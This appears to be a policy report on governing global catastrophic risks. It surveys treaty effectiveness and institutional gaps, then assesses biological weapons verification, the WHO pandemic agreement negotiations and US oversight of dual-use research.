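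Cihon and colleagues did not recommend either structure in general. They suggested monitoring whether the institutions that deal with AI contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. They also warned that the underlying problem might be geopolitical, in which case a new organisation would only give the same states another place to disagree. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the contest over the most advanced AI falls outside regime complex theory, because rival security programmes are not institutions governing a shared problem. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concludes, by contrast, that AI does fit the description of a regime complex. Both can be right, since states may cooperate on commercial standards while competing over military systems.

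### Who is responsible for which catastrophe

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), first published in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, is the broadest survey of these institutions. The two Cambridge researchers examined eight kinds of danger, including a category for risks that nobody has identified yet. They added inequality and ecological collapse as conditions that make societies more vulnerable. For each danger, they mapped the main treaties, organisations and expert networks, and described what these covered and left out.

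| Danger | What existed in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties, with inspections against the spread of weapons | Arsenals still large enough to cause a nuclear winter; little preparation for the aftermath |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Broad coverage of natural, accidental and deliberate harm | No verification for biological weapons; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
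| Climate change | Wide coverage of science, emissions and adaptation | Extreme warming and tipping points |
| Asteroid impact | Good detection and warning | Preparation for an impact |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Networks of scientists and observatories | No organisation with a mandate; no standard alert levels |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) | Non-binding moratorium | Almost no binding law on research or use |
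| Advanced AI | Expert groups and company self-regulation | No direct international law |
| Unknown risks | Early work on foresight | No established system for finding them |

Rhodes and Kemp concluded that no central body had the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophes or to foresee new ones. The UN's disaster office mostly dealt with natural hazards, and the Security Council's mandate covered conflict.

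Governance is not proportional to risk. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that supervolcanic eruptions occur about once every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once every several hundred thousand, so the eruptions are more than ten times as frequent. Asteroids nevertheless have a UN committee, a warning network and a group that plans space missions. This may be partly because people can do something about an asteroid, whereas nobody knows how to stop a large eruption. But governments could prepare for an eruption's effects. Like a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, it could darken the sky and ruin harvests for years. A single plan for feeding people through such a period would help with all three dangers, but each network leaves that work to general disaster agencies, which do not plan for losses on that scale. This is a good argument for a central body that coordinates preparation,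 even if separate institutions work on prevention.

The survey is better at finding missing mandates than at ranking them. Its maps were meant to be representative rather than complete, and the size of each gap was the researchers' judgement, not a measurement. Many details have also changed since 2019:

- Governments have agreed on a pandemic treaty, which *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* lists among the most important binding instruments for biosecurity, and created a UN scientific panel on AI.
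- In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. In January 2025 the asteroid warning network issued its first formal notice of a possible impact, and better observations removed the danger within weeks.
- New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.
- UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, after an attempt in 2012 to create an ombudsman for them had failed. The declaration is soft law.

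The finding that no organisation has authority over the whole range of dangers has held up better than the details. The loss of New START, a nuclear arms treaty, shows that international coverage of these dangers can shrink as well as grow.

### Whether treaties change anything

Countries can sign many agreements about a danger while it gets worse, as they have with climate change. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to find out whether treaties work. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

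Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security showed no measurable effect overall, and some appeared to do harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour, whereas an agreement to lower tariffs was associated with less.

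The team also compared four ways of holding states to treaties on subjects other than trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature that seemed to help, according to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They also saw signs that treaties negotiated in smaller forums had larger effects, perhaps because the text gets weaker as diplomats accommodate more countries. Researchers found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and none when they measured from the date it took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman think this means that negotiation itself changes what governments consider normal, but it could also mean that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

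Hoffman concludes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that, outside trade and finance, treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. There are several reasons for a more cautious conclusion.

The sample is small. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they could analyse 53 treaties. More than 250,000 exist, although many are between only two countries and so were outside the study. For most subjects, then, the finding is closer to a lack of evidence that the treaties work than to evidence that they don't. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some had too little rigorous research behind them.

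The way the team combined results may also favour trade. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, they converted each result to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). If a treaty improves an outcome by 2% and the standard error is 4%, the z-statistic is 0.5, too low to distinguish the effect from chance. With 100 times as much data, the standard error would be about 0.4% and the z-statistic about 5, although the treaty would do the same amount of good. Trade economists have enormous data sets, whereas researchers on humanitarian law often have data on only a few dozen wars. Some of the apparent advantage of trade treaties may therefore come from having more data.

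Selection is an older problem. Suppose 50 countries already avoid some abuse and 50 commit it. If 45 of the countries that avoid it join a treaty against it, along with five of the others, 90% of members will comply, compared with 10% of non-members, even though the treaty has changed nothing. If repressive governments join to improve their reputations, a treaty can instead look less effective than it is. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accept that selection is a problem but argue that a treaty can attract willing states and still restrain them afterwards. The result for the Convention on the Rights of the Child is especially hard to interpret, since every UN member except the United States has joined, leaving almost no countries for comparison.

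Selection may affect the finding about enforcement as well. States accept penalties more readily when they already expect to comply, so treaties with penalties might have done better even without them. Trade agreements are also easier to enforce. If one country raises its tariffs, another can raise its own in return, but no government can usefully retaliate against torture abroad by torturing its own citizens. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* makes this distinction and adds that disarmament depends on independent inspection, because one state's cheating threatens everyone. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* describes a similar divide between "benign" problems, where states want the same thing, and "malign" ones, where their interests conflict, so an average across both kinds is a poor guide to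 either.

Global catastrophes are even harder to study statistically, because such studies need outcomes that vary, such as trade flows or death rates. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so if the Non-Proliferation Treaty lowered the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%, no statistical study could detect the change.

The review is still a good reason not to assume that signing a treaty protects people. The researchers planned the comparisons by subject and by enforcement in a protocol published beforehand, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not pick these results after seeing the data. The Montreal Protocol, probably the most successful environmental treaty, also fits the finding about enforcement, because its members agreed to stop trading the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out.

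### Six questions for any regime complex

*The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* models how much environmental treaties could achieve based on their membership, budget, secretariat, scientific body, enforcement and ability to adapt. These factors, together with the surveys and the history of other institutions, suggest six questions for judging a network that deals with a catastrophic danger.

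1. Does a mandate cover the catastrophic case? An institution can be responsible for a subject but not for its worst outcomes. The climate treaties deal with expected warming, but Rhodes and Kemp found no procedure in them for an approaching tipping point.
2. Are the actors that matter bound? The model weights members by their share of the world economy, which gives the biodiversity convention 0.714 out of 1 because the United States has not joined. For a dangerous technology, the weights should reflect who can build it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has more than 70 members, and none of them has any.
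3. Can compliance be checked? Somebody other than the party concerned has to be able to detect a breach while there is time to respond. A breach should also have a cost, since oversight alone did not seem to help in Hoffman's review.
4. Is there a standing science review? A permanent panel that reports on a schedule can notice a new danger that no government has asked about.
5. Are staff and money adequate? In 2019 about 500 people worked for the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, while three supported the ban on biological ones.
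6. Can rules be updated quickly? The time needed to change a rule should be shorter than the time in which the technology changes. A technical annex that members can amend by majority vote is much faster than a new treaty that every country has to ratify.

Adding the answers into a score would be a mistake, because excellent scientists and inspectors are of little use if the only country building the weapon has not joined. The answers differ greatly between the networks for the ozone layer and for solar geoengineering.

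| Question | Ozone layer | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Covers the main chemicals that destroy ozone | A 1976 convention covers only military or hostile use |
| Actors bound | Every UN member | The United States is outside the convention that adopted the moratorium |
| Compliance | Countries report data, and scientists can check it against air samples | No inspections |
| Science review | Panels report at least every four years | Occasional reports |
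| Staff and money | A secretariat and a fund for poorer countries | No institution of its own |
| Updating | Members can tighten existing limits by majority, and the change binds everyone | Non-binding decisions |

Scientists have already used the air samples to detect a breach. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising when they should have been falling. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

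Ozone was also an easier problem than most. A few companies made the chemicals, and some had substitutes to sell. States build strong institutions where they already want to cooperate, so good answers to the six questions do not prove that the institutions caused the success. Bad answers are more informative, because rivals have little reason to trust an agreement that nobody can check.

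## Judging the international rules on biological weapons and pandemics

Over fifty years, governments have written five main sets of rules on dangerous pathogens, most of them after a particular scare, such as the SARS outbreak of 2003 or COVID-19. They have never put one body in charge of these pathogens.

| Instrument | What it does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Bans states from developing, making, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons | Inspections |
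| Secretary-General's Mechanism (late 1980s) | Lets the head of the UN send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack | Permanent inspectors, and any role before an attack |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Obliges every UN member to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups | Penalties for states that don't |
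| International Health Regulations (revised 2005) | Obliges states to watch for outbreaks and report serious ones to the World Health Organization (WHO) | Penalties for late reports |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement (adopted 2025) | Sets duties on preventing pandemics and sharing vaccines | A finished annex, so no state can sign it yet |

The first three deal with weapons and the last two with disease of any origin. At the start of an outbreak, nobody may know which set applies, because patients go to the same hospitals whether the virus is engineered or natural. The WHO can help explain where an outbreak came from. But UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that such advice is not a finding that a state broke the ban.

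The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *The Next 50 Years* (2025), an explainer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). It has no list of banned germs and defines a biological weapon by its purpose, so anthrax bacteria that are legal in a vaccine laboratory would be illegal in a weapons plant. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) concludes that this definition can cover future technology, but that malicious intent is hard to prove, which is largely why the treaty has no verification system.

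### A ban without inspections

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons in 1968, although its officials thought a fully effective system of checks was "beyond the wit of man to devise". As a partial substitute, its 1969 draft proposed that if a state complained of a biological attack, the UN Secretary-General would investigate and report to the Security Council.

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention. UNIDIR notes that the word "verification" does not appear in it. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation of themselves or their allies. The treaty's other safeguards are duties to pass national laws and to help the victims of an attack.

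President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while the American and British governments suspected a leak from a weapons plant. Neither government complained to the UN Security Council, probably because the Soviet Union would have vetoed an investigation. American and Soviet officials discussed the outbreak privately but settled very little.

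Russia admitted the programme only after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Yeltsin told the American and British leaders privately, and Russia's official declaration in 1992 acknowledged it. A team of American and Russian scientists then found that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on the day of the release. In September 1992 the three governments agreed to short-notice visits to one another's biological sites. They completed three rounds of visits before the arrangement broke down, and they never established whether Russia had ended the whole programme.

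South Africa ratified the convention in 1975 and also ran a secret programme after joining, though a far smaller one. Daily Maverick's *Peace-driven science rises from the ashes of apartheid-era bioterrorism* (2026) puts the apartheid government's programme, Project Coast, at about 20 scientists and 145 employees at its height. South Africa's foreign ministry has filed reports under the convention since 1993 and has consistently called for legally binding verification.

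### The protocol that failed

In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants and defensive research. They meant these confidence-building measures as a stopgap until they could negotiate something stronger. In every year up to 2018, fewer than half of the members filed a report.

The Soviet revelations and the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War led governments to reconsider verification. A group of government experts examined 21 possible measures, from satellite images to inspections. It concluded in 1993 that none would be enough alone, but that some combinations could increase confidence that states were complying.

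Negotiators began work on a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty, in 1995. Supporters of strong checks took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model and wanted four things:

- declarations of relevant sites, including defence laboratories and parts of the biotechnology industry;
- routine visits to those sites, without any accusation;
- short-notice investigations of any site that another member suspected;
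- investigations on the ground after an alleged attack.

Several governments held practice inspections at their own facilities. Similar trials had helped the chemical weapons negotiators reach agreement a few years earlier, but these did not persuade the states that opposed visits. By 2001 the draft was full of competing proposals in square brackets. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) counted 1,222 opening brackets and 1,221 closing ones. That March the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced the draft with his own compromise.

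The United States rejected the proposed biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001. *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (State Department, International Information Programs, 2001) contains Ambassador Donald Mahley's statement of the reasons. He said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, possibly tens of thousands, and that they kept opening, closing and moving. Any list would therefore be incomplete and arbitrary, and inspectors would visit only some of the sites on it. He argued that most visits would be to countries with large biotechnology industries, which he considered the least likely to cheat, and that visits could expose company secrets and American defences against biological attack. He also objected to other countries' attempts to use the protocol to weaken export controls, and doubted that the text met the conditions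 for Senate approval.

One can consistently argue that inspectors would find no evidence in a weapons laboratory and would learn commercial secrets in a legitimate one. A weapons laboratory can sterilise its equipment before a visit, but a drug company cannot hide the size of its tanks, from which a competitor could estimate how much the company expects to sell.

Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* quotes an official as saying that the United States was the only country at that session that did not support the protocol. It also reports that Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, thought the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, disagreed, saying it would have "embraced" the protocol.

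The talks might have failed even if the United States had accepted the chairman's text. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and four other countries had asked to go back to the old bracketed draft. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reported at the time that some diplomats suspected other delegations of praising the chairman's text to "score cheap points", knowing that Washington was about to reject it. The American decision ended the talks before several other governments had to say whether they would accept inspections.

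### Could inspectors find a weapons programme?

Inspectors can check compliance with a nuclear treaty by weighing the uranium that enters a plant and comparing it with what comes out. This method works poorly for biological weapons because biologists can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial. They can also use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons.

The number of sites also makes inspection difficult. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities and a team of four inspectors visits each one once a year for five days. That comes to 200,000 working days. If each inspector works 200 days a year, inspecting that one country would require 1,000 inspectors.

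Random visits to fewer sites would mostly produce false alarms. Suppose one of the 10,000 sites makes weapons, inspectors have a 50% chance of recognising it when they visit, and they wrongly suspect 1% of innocent sites. They would raise about 200 false alarms for every real discovery. If they could first use other evidence to narrow the search to 100 sites that include the guilty one, they would raise only about two. This supports Mahley's objection to visiting a nearly random set of facilities, as well as the 1993 experts' recommendation to combine several kinds of evidence.

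In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq learned from suppliers that the country had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological agents for weapons. The inspectors needed four years to get this admission, even though Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and they had powers that no government would grant in peacetime.

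The tools have improved since. Revill and colleagues note that commercial satellite images in the early 1990s could not show objects smaller than five to ten metres, but that hundreds of commercial satellites now photograph the Earth. Analysts can search trade records, scientific papers and national laws online. Laboratories can compare the genes of a germ used in an attack with those of known strains, which may help trace its source.

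Other advances make cheating easier. Disposable growth tanks let a factory change products quickly, and automated laboratories run experiments for customers elsewhere. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues that lists of pathogens and inspections of buildings are increasingly inadequate.

Much of the disagreement is about how certain verification has to be. American officials took the term from nuclear arms control, where it implied something close to proof. Revill and colleagues use it to mean greater assurance and a fair way to investigate suspicions. Even a weak system could meet that standard. If inspectors had only a 10% chance of exposing the Soviet programme each year, independent of other years, they would have had an 81% chance of exposing it over the 16 years from 1975 to 1991. Expecting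 those odds might have deterred a government from starting such a programme.

Verification therefore looks feasible against a large state programme, with its factories, test ranges and thousands of employees. It looks much less promising against a programme the size of Project Coast, and least promising against a few people in a rented laboratory. Such small efforts still matter for extinction risk, because a contagious pathogen spreads by itself and nobody would need to make it by the tonne. Revill and colleagues thought in 2022 that a weapon capable of mass casualties probably still required specialist knowledge and considerable time and money. AI models have since matched expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, so lack of expertise is probably a smaller obstacle now.

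### Small steps since 2001

After the collapse, members held yearly meetings on less divisive subjects and in 2006 agreed to create a small support unit. Some opened their laboratories voluntarily. In 2016, for instance, the German defence ministry let 20 foreign experts examine its microbiology institute in Munich, and they found nothing inconsistent with the treaty. Such visits give inspectors practice and reassure neighbours, but a government with a secret programme is unlikely to volunteer for one.

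Before 2022, only Cuba had called a formal meeting of all members of the Biological Weapons Convention to discuss a suspected violation. In 1997 it accused the United States of releasing insects that had ravaged its potato crop. Both countries were satisfied with how the meeting went, although it reached no verdict. In 2022 Russia called the second such meeting, accusing the United States of supporting weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia then became the first member to take a complaint to the Security Council, where only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten council members abstained.

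Most governments found the Russian evidence unconvincing. The vote also showed that the procedure offers little to a country with a well-founded complaint, because any one of the three opponents could have blocked the investigation alone.

Allegations of this kind also kept the convention's review conference that December from agreeing on how well members were carrying out the treaty, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a policy brief from GCSP, a Geneva security institute. The conference did create a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. In December 2023 the group held the first serious discussion of verification since 2001. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, thought the group had moved past the old quarrel over the failed protocol, but he still saw a gap between what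 was technically possible and how governments viewed it. American policy also shifted in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software could help choose which sites to visit, but governments would still have to agree to let inspectors in.

The working group met for the ninth time in August 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group has to make recommendations in seven areas, including verification, and had one more session, with five negotiating days, to finish. Delegates made the most progress on a permanent mechanism for reviewing science and technology, moving closer to agreement on how often it would report to members and on collecting its findings for each review conference.

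Members remained divided over transfers of equipment and expertise. The convention bars them from helping anyone make biological weapons, but it also promises them access to biology for peaceful purposes. Some countries want freer transfers, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports they consider dangerous. Mahley complained of the same dispute in 2001. Because the group works by consensus, this dispute could hold up proposals that nobody otherwise opposes. The group's last session is in December 2026, and the next review conference is in 2027.

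### An agreement that no country can sign yet

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks. They agreed on almost everything except the details of one bargain, called pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they left to an annex. Under this bargain, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and its genetic sequence, and in return would get a share of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies make from them.

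Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of what they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. For a billion doses, the target would be 200 million, at least 100 million of them free. The annex has to specify which companies this applies to and what they would have to sign.

The agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO members, adopts the annex. Developing countries had good reason to insist on this order, because ratifying the other duties first would have left them with little to bargain with.

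Timing makes the bargain hard to enforce. A country that discovers a new virus loses its leverage over companies once it publishes the sequence. The vaccines it wants in return become available only months later, when richer customers are also asking for them. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO in 2007, after learning that a company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days.

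Richer countries worry more about speed. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, scientists took nearly three months to sequence the virus and share the result. In 2020 they did the same for the COVID-19 virus in days, and companies began designing vaccines almost at once. Any form or contract that researchers must complete before they can get a sequence could lead to deaths by delaying this work.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, gives a detailed account of the eighth round of talks, held in September 2026. He writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on the side of developing countries. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* covers the round before it. The two describe these disagreements:

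| Question | Many developing countries | Many developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see genetic sequences? | Users who have accepted enforceable terms | Anyone, anonymously |
| When must a country report a pathogen? | After it has assessed the risk | Within 24 hours of identifying it |
| Which pathogens are covered? | A defined set, so that duties are clear | An open-ended set |
| When are benefits due? | Also in early outbreaks and smaller emergencies | Some would limit them to pandemics |

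According to Ramakrishnan, the European Union fears that a country might find a dangerous virus and not report it because nobody is ill yet. Other countries reply that their scientists may find such viruses in remote animal populations, where the viruses threaten no one. The negotiators agreed on a rough sequence: a country assesses and identifies the pathogen, tells the WHO, and releases samples and data through approved laboratories and databases, with a permanent label on each item. They did not agree on whether any of these steps would be compulsory.

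The Africa Group wants a "federated" system in which samples and data would stay with the country or region that found them (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A manufacturer would need both an access agreement with that country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean region, rejected the argument that companies can get the sequences anyway, and said countries will share faster "when they can see what comes back".

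The developing countries are right that anonymous access would undermine the bargain, because the WHO cannot hold a company to its terms without knowing that the company used the data. Registration need not slow science much. GISAID, the database through which scientists shared millions of COVID-19 sequences, requires users to identify themselves and accept its conditions. The federated model could cause longer delays, because a company studying a virus in 30 countries could need 30 agreements to get all the data, unless every country used the same standard form.

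Members had planned to finish the annex by May 2026. When they could not, they moved the deadline to May 2027, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The ninth round, in November 2026, also ended without agreement. The new co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou of France, called it remarkably constructive, and News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* lists further rounds for January, February and March. Even if the assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, almost seven and a half years after the first known cases of COVID-19, 60 countries will still have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

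### The six questions applied

The mandates cover the worst cases unusually well. A state that built a pathogen capable of killing most of humanity would break the Biological Weapons Convention however it made the pathogen, and the International Health Regulations apply to an outbreak from any source. The convention may not cover microbes designed to destroy materials such as plastics. Risky research with a peaceful purpose is largely left to national rules.

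The convention also has broad membership, with 189 members according to Fakti's *The New Danger*, which names Egypt, Syria and Israel among the countries outside it. Resolution 1540 binds those three anyway, because the Security Council can impose duties on every UN member without asking each to ratify them. But the resolution requires them only to control private groups and does not ban a government's own weapons. The health rules have a larger gap in membership. The United States, home to several of the world's largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026 and is therefore outside the talks on sharing vaccines.

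Checking for violations is the weakest part of the system, and it is weaker before an attack than after one. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack without asking the Security Council, so no country can veto the decision, but the team needs permission to enter the country concerned. UN experts used this mechanism to confirm a sarin attack in Syria in 2013, but UNIDIR found in 2019 that nobody had used it for a biological incident. The WHO can do somewhat better with natural outbreaks, partly because sick people are harder to hide than a laboratory. It may also act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and a government must answer its questions within 24 hours.

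Members of the Biological Weapons Convention receive papers from governments and invited experts, but they still have no permanent scientific panel to warn them about new techniques. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a scientific advisory board since the 1990s. The mechanism the working group discussed in August would fill this gap, and it is the reform most likely to come out of the 2027 conference.

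The international body for biological weapons has far fewer resources than its chemical counterpart. In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp reported that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had about 500 staff and €70 million a year, while the biological support unit had three staff. The chemical body's budget has since passed €80 million, and it serves 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The biological unit gained one post in 2023, and its four staff serve 189 countries.

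This difference is partly due to the two bodies' duties. The chemical inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons, which ended in 2023, and they still visit chemical plants. The biological unit has no inspection duties, so ten times the money would not let it verify compliance. With a few more scientists, though, it could read the yearly reports closely and help members who struggle to file them.

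The rules differ most in how quickly they can be updated. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention decide by consensus at conferences about five years apart, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals. The slower process does limited damage to the ban on biological weapons, which is defined broadly enough that it rarely needs to change, but the procedures do need updating. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a complaint that the core rules for the Secretary-General's investigations have not changed since 1990. Experts did revise the technical appendices in 2007. A review could bring in modern laboratory methods, but it would also let governments that dislike the Secretary-General's independence try to limit it.

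The health regulations change much faster, because an amendment binds every country that does not reject it by a deadline. In June 2024 members created a higher alert level called a pandemic emergency, which took effect in September 2025. The United States rejected the amendments but could not stop them from applying to other countries.

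## Judging national oversight of dangerous biological research

International law leaves risky but peaceful biology mostly to national governments. American rules matter most because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. These rules cover dual-use research, which has a good purpose but produces results that could also help someone cause harm. For instance, an experiment that shows how a bird flu virus might adapt to people could help both vaccine designers and terrorists.

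American officials wrote most of the rules in response to an attack, an accident or an alarming paper.

| Event | Rule that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A white supremacist buys plague bacteria by post (1995) | Law controlling shipments of listed pathogens (1996) | 1 year |
| Anthrax letters kill five people (2001) | Law extending the controls to possession (2002) | 8 months |
| Papers on a deadlier mousepox virus (2001) and a synthetic poliovirus (2002) | Fink report, which only gave advice (2004) | 2 to 3 years |
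| Two laboratories make bird flu spread between mammals (2011) | First federal policy on dual-use research (2012) | Under a year |
| Accidents at federal laboratories (2014) | Funding pause (2014), then a review framework (2017) | 4 months, then 3 years |
| COVID-19 pandemic (from 2019) | Wider policy (2024), then an order to replace it (2025) | 4 to 5 years |

### How well the rules fitted the events

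In 1995 it was legal to own plague bacteria in the United States, so prosecutors charged Larry Wayne Harris, who had bought some, with fraud. A 1996 law regulated the transfer of select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a government list, but not their possession. Congress closed that gap after the anthrax letters. Laboratories that hold select agents now need government authorisation, and the FBI checks the background of everyone with access.

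The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the background checks required by the 2002 law would probably not have stopped him, because he had worked with anthrax for years with the Army's approval. A 2010 presidential order led to stricter vetting of people who handle the most dangerous agents.

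The Fink report, by a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven kinds of experiment that needed review before they began, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or making a vaccine useless against it. The government responded in 2004 by creating an advisory board, which had no power to stop an experiment. When two laboratories used NIH money to make bird flu more transmissible, the board didn't see the work until the papers were finished. It asked the journals to leave out details in December 2011, then reversed its position in March 2012. The first federal policy on dual-use research came out that month. Specialists had described the danger eight years earlier, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the delay. A likelier cause is that the agency best placed to review the research also wanted to fund it.

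In 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention handled live anthrax that colleagues thought was dead. Another CDC laboratory had shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu, and workers found smallpox vials from the 1950s in a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Nobody fell ill, and these were failures of routine laboratory practice, but the White House responded by pausing funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability. The accidents supported the pause only indirectly, by showing that mistakes happen even in well-equipped laboratories. NIH did not propose a biosafety policy for all hazardous biological material until August 2026 (NIH, 2026). The policy would replace guidelines that date from just after the Asilomar conference.

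NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review experiments that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Agencies had to refer a project only if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create such a pathogen, and Congress's auditor complained in 2023 that the department had not explained what this meant. The 2012 policy covered only 15 listed agents, and none was a coronavirus, although SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003.

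Acting early did not guarantee a good rule either. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to build the smallpox virus without permission, when doing so was still very difficult. The law covered any virus with at least 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). DNA manufacturers feared that filling an innocent order could implicate them in a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Two years after the law passed, the advisory board recommended repealing it.

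### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy widened the list of agents and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it. The order also required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and to suspend potentially dangerous work elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

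The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) justified the executive order partly by saying that laboratory accidents had likely caused COVID-19 and the 1977 flu pandemic. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* rejected that account of COVID-19. Scientists still disagree about where the virus came from, but the argument for oversight doesn't depend on the answer, because it can rest on the laboratory accidents of 2014, which nobody disputes.

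The government missed both of the order's main deadlines for new rules.

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions check their projects for NIH | 30 June 2025, at 12 days' notice | Agencies suspended 40 projects during 2025 |
| New rules on buying synthetic DNA | August 2025 | 15 months late |
| New policy on dangerous research | September 2025 | More than 10 months late |
| Independent review body | 18 October 2026 | Unclear |
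| Guidance for institutions, and a list of foreign entities of concern | 17 November 2026 | Unclear |
| Review panels at universities and other institutions | 16 January 2027 | Not yet due |

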